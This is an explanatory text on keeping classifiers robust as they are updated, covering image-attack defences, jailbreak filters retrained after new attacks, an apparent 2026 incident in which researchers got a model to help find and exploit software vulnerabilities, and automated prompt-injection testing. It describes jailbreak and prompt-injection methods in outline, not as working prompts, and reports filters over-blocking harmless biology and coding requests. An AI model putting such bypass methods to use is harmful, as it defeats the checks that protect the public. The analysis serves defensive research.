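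Other researchers have found the same forgetting and tried similar remedies. *Defense without Forgetting* (2024) uses pseudo-replay, which replays artificial examples instead of stored ones. *Sustainable Self-evolution Adversarial Training* (2024) replays earlier adversarial examples and adds a term to preserve accuracy on unaltered images.

Unlike most real defenders, Dai and colleagues' defender receives a program that carries out the new attack, so it can generate as many examples as it needs. A security team may have only a few altered images and no idea how the attacker made them. *Continual Adversarial Defense* (2023) studies this harder case, with a defender that adapts from a few examples using limited memory. The defender's performance tends to level off as attacks accumulate, which its developers take as a sign that a network might need few further updates once it has adapted to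 enough different attacks. An attacker who studies the updated network and designs a new attack for it would be a harder test than a prepared list of attacks.

Even with the better method in the table, an attacker who can use all four attacks fools the network on 65% of images. The earlier sections' limits on the number of successful attacks assumed that some classifier in H withstands every attack, and nobody has found such a network for these images. Without one, attacks can keep succeeding no matter how many times the network is updated.

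### Attacks made for an older model

A classifier that keeps changing is also harder to test. An altered image that fools the current model may fail after an update only because the boundary has moved, even though a new search might fool the updated model just as easily. Cairns, Brito da Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Adversarial Robustness in Fuzzy ARTMAP*, studied this problem with Fuzzy ARTMAP, which sees each example once and stores none of them. It represents what it has learned as labeled boxes in the input space. It gives a new image the label of the best-matching box, then enlarges a box or adds a new one.

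Cairns and colleagues trained the learner on handwritten digits from the USPS collection in several ways, and attacked the final model with two kinds of altered images. They made one kind for a separate neural network and the other directly for the final model. The table gives the accuracy averaged over a range of attack strengths, for images that the model classifies correctly when nobody has altered them:

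| Adversarial training | Images made for another network | Images made for the final model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.4% | 21.7% |
| On attacks against an old snapshot | 63.8% | 12.6% |
| On attacks against the current model | 57.3% | 25.9% |
| In two stages, on successful attacks only | 59.4% | 28.2% |

A tester who used only borrowed images would choose the model trained on attacks against an old snapshot, even though it is the weakest of the four against a direct attack. On all four image collections, this training made the model more vulnerable to direct attack than no adversarial training at all. The two-stage method, which starts with weak attacks and moves on to stronger ones, did best against direct attack on all four collections. It also increased the number of boxes for the digits from about 6,000 to 14,000.

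The study shows directly that training on outdated attacks can fail. Its evidence about outdated tests is less direct, because the borrowed images came from a different kind of network, not an earlier version of the same model. Fuzzy ARTMAP is also far simpler than the networks Dai and colleagues updated. But the reasoning holds for any classifier that changes while in use. A test result applies only to the version the tester attacked, so the defender has to generate new attacks after each update.

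The same is true of the signals used to decide when a classifier should abstain. Before adversarial training, altered digits matched their boxes slightly less well than unaltered ones, so it was reasonable to send images with low match scores to a person. In random pairs of one altered and one unaltered digit, the altered digit had the lower score 72% of the time. After training on successful attacks, this fell to 38%, so an operator who kept the old rule would send people mainly unaltered digits and let the altered ones through.

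## Jailbreak filters updated after each new attack

Some chatbot developers now retrain their filters when a new kind of attack appears. A chatbot runs on a large language model, which its developer trains to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is a harmful request reworded so that the model answers it anyway. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) defines a jailbreak much like an attack in the perturbation games. The attacker turns a harmful request x into another request z, and the attack succeeds if a judge decides that the model's response to z fulfils x. In the terms of the earlier sections, x is the clean input and z belongs to its perturbation set.

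An input filter is a separate classifier that checks each request before it reaches the model and blocks those it classifies as harmful. An output filter checks the model's response instead. This either delays the response or lets part of it reach the user before the check is complete.

### Rapid response

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, started from the observation that outsiders had broken many defences against jailbreaks within hours of release. They proposed to accept that a new attack will work at first, and to block its whole family, meaning all requests that use the same strategy, after seeing a few examples. The procedure has four steps:

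1. The developer detects a successful jailbreak, after the model has already answered.
2. A language model writes variants of it, which apply the same strategy to other harmful requests.
3. The developer retrains the filter on the original example, the variants and an equal number of harmless requests.
4. The developer resets the filter's threshold so that it blocks about as many harmless requests as before, and puts the new filter into service.

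When Peng and colleagues retrained a filter on one example of each strategy, repeated to fill the training set, 12% of the test attacks still succeeded. When they used 1,000 variants of each example instead, about 1.3% succeeded. A filter that learned only the exact wording of each jailbreak would be little better than the patching learner in the first section.

Peng and colleagues found that the language model often wrote variants that no longer asked for anything harmful. The training set apparently included these failures as attacks, since it held about 1,000 variants per strategy, the same as the number of attempts. Some of the filter's training labels were therefore wrong even though no attacker had tampered with them. Replacing the weakest variant-writing model with the strongest lowered the success rate of attacks by about 40%, though results did not improve steadily across the models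 in between.

### One example of each attack

Peng and colleagues built a benchmark from six published attack strategies and three language models, GPT-4o, Llama-3-Instruct-8B and Mistral-7B-Instruct. They ran the strategies on three separate sets of 100 harmful requests. The defender learned from examples in the first set, as few as one per strategy. The second set tested the defender against the same strategies on new requests, and the third tested it against an altered version of each strategy. The researchers used another language model to judge whether each attack had succeeded, and treated its verdict as correct.

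They compared five ways of updating the defence, all of which used the variants. The first retrained the filter as described above. The second left the filter unchanged but showed it the five most similar past attacks alongside each new request. The third trained a simple linear classifier on a numerical summary of each request. In the fourth, a language model wrote text patterns that block any matching request. In the fifth, a language model wrote short safety reminders that the system appends to requests resembling past attacks.

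Retraining the filter worked best. After one example of each strategy, it cut the attack success rate by a factor of more than 240 on the same strategies and more than 15 on altered ones. An attack that used to succeed 48% of the time would then succeed less than 0.2% of the time, or less than 3.2% if altered. Text patterns cut the success rate by a factor of more than 15 on the same strategies, but they lost much more of their effect on altered ones, probably because a pattern depends on particular wording.

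Peng and colleagues measured the effect on ordinary users by running the updated defences on WildChat, a public collection of real requests to ChatGPT. All five methods refused more harmless requests than the original system did, and the retrained filter added the fewest refusals. This result is probably too favourable, because the retrained filter had learned from other WildChat requests, while the original filter most likely had not. WildChat also leaves out requests that automated tools flagged as inappropriate, so it probably contains few harmless requests that look harmful, such as a nurse's question about overdoses.

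The benchmark also makes the defender's task easier by assuming that the developer can recognise a successful jailbreak after the fact. It fixes the test attacks in advance, too, so the attacker is closer to an oblivious adversary than to one who studies the new filter and tries again. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that someone who knew the update procedure might design attacks to exploit it. Because the filter learns from all six strategies at once, the benchmark cannot detect the forgetting that Dai and colleagues found in image classifiers after a series of updates.

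### Filters in service

The benchmark's language models date from 2023 and 2024, but commercial products now use the procedure. Some of the procedure's inventors worked at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), the company filters requests and responses for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Slower, more powerful classifiers then search the traffic for jailbreaks the filters missed. Contractors watch public forums and black markets, and outsiders can earn between $1,500 and $26,000 for reporting a universal jailbreak, one that works on most questions in a domain.

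Anthropic reports that it can often fix a weakness within one to ten days by adjusting the filters, but when an attack exposes a more fundamental problem, the fix may take weeks or months. A new filter takes only 30 to 40 minutes to train and one to two hours to evaluate, but deploying it can take days.

The company tested the procedure on about 16,000 prompts from people it had invited to attack an earlier filter. It sorted the prompts by date, trained on variants of the first half and tested on the second half. The attack success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%. This test is more realistic than the 2024 benchmark because the later prompts include any new attacks people came up with over time. But those people were attacking the old filter and had no chance to probe the new one. Even at a success rate of 0.53% per attempt, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 41% chance of at least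 one success, if attempts succeeded independently.

After the update, the filter also blocked more harmless material. On a set of graduate-level biology questions, the share wrongly blocked rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic expected that training on more examples of harmless biology would correct this. If it did not, five updates that each raised the share by the same amount would leave the filter wrongly blocking more than a third of such questions.

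Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes one repair. The company released the model Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Researchers at Amazon found a way past its safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June, after learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone. It then trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and the model returned the next day.

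The suspension lasted 19 days, but that included a government review, so it doesn't measure how fast Anthropic can patch a filter. The suspension kept attackers out while the company worked on the repair, but it also kept out everyone else, as a filter that abstains on every input would. Anthropic maintains that the technique gave access to nothing dangerous, since weaker models already available could find the same vulnerabilities. It has also announced a team to watch the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock.

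Developers also retrain filters to make them less strict. Fable 5 launched with a filter that blocked almost all questions about biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that staff spent several weeks rewriting the rules that define what the filter should block, generating new training data from those rules and retraining the filter. In the company's tests, the new filter diverted about 85% fewer biology requests. Anthropic checked that it still generally catches harmful requests but published no figure for how many it misses, so outsiders can't tell how much of the drop came from a better filter and how much from a more lenient one.

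When Fable 5's filter blocks a request, the system passes it to a less capable model. This is a form of abstention not covered in the earlier sections. It inconveniences legitimate users less than a refusal would, and handling many suspicious requests takes computing time instead of human reviewers' time.

Some of the attacks used to update the filters come from outside testers. Anthropic reports that AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found blind spots in its filters. They also built a program that automatically turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one. Like the imperfect attack oracles described earlier, such a program can show that a filter is vulnerable but not that it is safe.

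### Prompt injection

OpenAI's update loop for defending against prompt injection starts with an automated attacker. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page, email or document, hoping an AI agent will obey them. The user is the victim, not the attacker as in a jailbreak.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company repeatedly searches for attacks on its web browser's agent and retrains the agent against them. OpenAI trained a language model to attack the agent through reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that leads to success. When this attacker discovers a new class of attack, OpenAI trains a new version of the agent on the attacks that currently succeed, and also uses them to improve monitoring and other safeguards around the agent. By December 2025, a version trained this way had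 reached all users of the browser.

Peng and colleagues' procedure begins with an attack on the live system, but OpenAI's can begin before any outsider has found the weakness. OpenAI's automated attacker can see the agent's reasoning, which outsiders cannot, and OpenAI reports that it found strategies that human testers had missed. OpenAI also plans to feed attacks that it observes in use into the same loop. The loop has produced at least one update, but OpenAI gives no success rates before or after it, no count of legitimate instructions that the new agent ignores, and no time from discovery to repair, so its account doesn't show how much safer the update made the agent.

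### Rounds, labels and classes

In the prediction game, the learner can update after every mistake, but a jailbreak filter changes only when the developer issues a patch. The closest equivalent to a round is therefore the whole period from one patch to the next. Until the next patch, attackers can use the same jailbreak as often as they like, just as they can resubmit a malicious file while its label is pending, so even a firm limit on the number of jailbreak families that ever succeed would not limit the number of harmful answers.

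The judge's verdict serves as the label. In Xu and colleagues' definition, the judge compares the response with the original harmful request. Benchmark researchers know that request because they started from it, but an operator sees only the reworded version and has to infer what the sender wanted. The operator also gets labels only for attacks that someone notices.

People can also disagree about whether an attack counts as a jailbreak. SecurityWeek reports that when a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, Anthropic replied that the demonstration had only gotten past the model's own refusals. In the company's view, a true jailbreak would have to bypass the core safeguards and give meaningful help with a task such as a sophisticated cyberattack.

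To make such judgments more consistent, Anthropic drafted a scale in 2026 that rates jailbreaks from 0 to 4 by how much they help an attacker, how many tasks they work on, and how easy they are to use and to find. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has since published a similar scheme, which is open for comment until 21 December, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. These ratings give errors different weights, unlike a plain count of mistakes. Both schemes measure how much a jailbreak helps relative to the tools attackers already have, so as those tools improve, the same response to the same request can drop from a serious rating to zero. This is real drift, and it can happen even if neither the attacker nor the filter changes.

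The class H consists of all the filters that retraining could produce. The filter in Peng and colleagues' benchmark has 8 billion weights. If each weight takes up 16 bits, the class has up to 2^128,000,000,000 members, and the halving algorithm's bound is 128 billion mistakes. Developers adjust one network by gradient descent instead of using halving, and this method has no mistake bound or regret bound.

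The cap on successful attacks in the perturbation games also requires that H contain a classifier no attacker can fool, and for some requests no such classifier can exist. As Anthropic points out, a penetration tester who breaks into a client's network does much the same work as a criminal, and the difference is who does it and with whose permission. If both send the same words, a filter that reads only those words must misclassify one of them. Checking users' identities can resolve some of these conflicts because it gives the system information that isn't in the text. Anthropic already vets some customers and lets them use models without the weapons filters.

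The theory also assumes that the learner can trust its labelled examples. *Rapid Poison* (2026) found that attackers can poison this kind of update loop, and the limits that Kloft and Laskov derived for a much simpler detector don't apply to it.

### One day in ten

Even without a mistake bound, a developer can estimate how much of the time some known attack works. If a new family of jailbreaks appears every ten days and the developer blocks each one a day after attackers first use it, a known attack can get past the filter one day in ten, or about 36 days a year.

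More generally, if new families arrive every G days and each works for D days, the filter is open for a share D/G of the time. Once D reaches G, it is always open. If families instead arrive at random times, with an average of one every G days, their open periods sometimes overlap, and the share is 1 − e^(−D/G). For G = 10, the results are:

| Days from first use to patch | Open, regular arrivals | Open, random arrivals |
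|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 20% | 18% |
| 5 | 50% | 39% |
| 10 | 100% | 63% |

In 2025, Anthropic expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on 10–20% of days or fewer. It did not publish a calculation behind this estimate. If a typical repair took five days, the middle of the company's range for quick fixes, such jailbreaks would have to appear about once every 50 days for one to be available on 10% of days.

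There is some evidence that jailbreaks that defeat a filter across many questions are rare. In a public challenge, Anthropic asked people to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons from a model behind an earlier filter. Of the 339 who succeeded on the first question, only four succeeded on all eight, and they averaged about 50 hours each. But the company cautions that the filters it deployed are smaller and set to block fewer harmless requests, so they may be easier to defeat.

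A new filter takes less than an hour to train, so faster training would hardly reduce the exposure. The delay before the developer notices an attack matters much more. If attackers keep each new family of jailbreaks secret for nine days and the developer patches it on the tenth, the filter is always vulnerable, even though each patch takes only a day. Paying for reports is one way to shorten the delay. Anthropic's highest reward works out to $520 an hour for 50 hours of work, which may persuade a skilled person to report a jailbreak instead of selling it.

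The share of time a filter is open to attack can also understate the share of attacks that succeed, because more people try a jailbreak once it is public. If a filter is open 10% of the time and attackers make ten times as many attempts on an open day as on a closed one, about 53% of all attempts arrive while it is open.

The harm an open day allows depends on what the attacker needs. Anthropic assumes that an amateur would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to build a weapon. Someone who needs help on 30 particular days would get it on about three of them. But someone who can save up the questions and ask them all at once would wait only about four days, on average, for the filter to open. The company accepts that its protection is weaker against threats that need only a little help. If a single answer could cause irreparable harm, a filter that is open one day in ten does little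 more than delay the attacker briefly.
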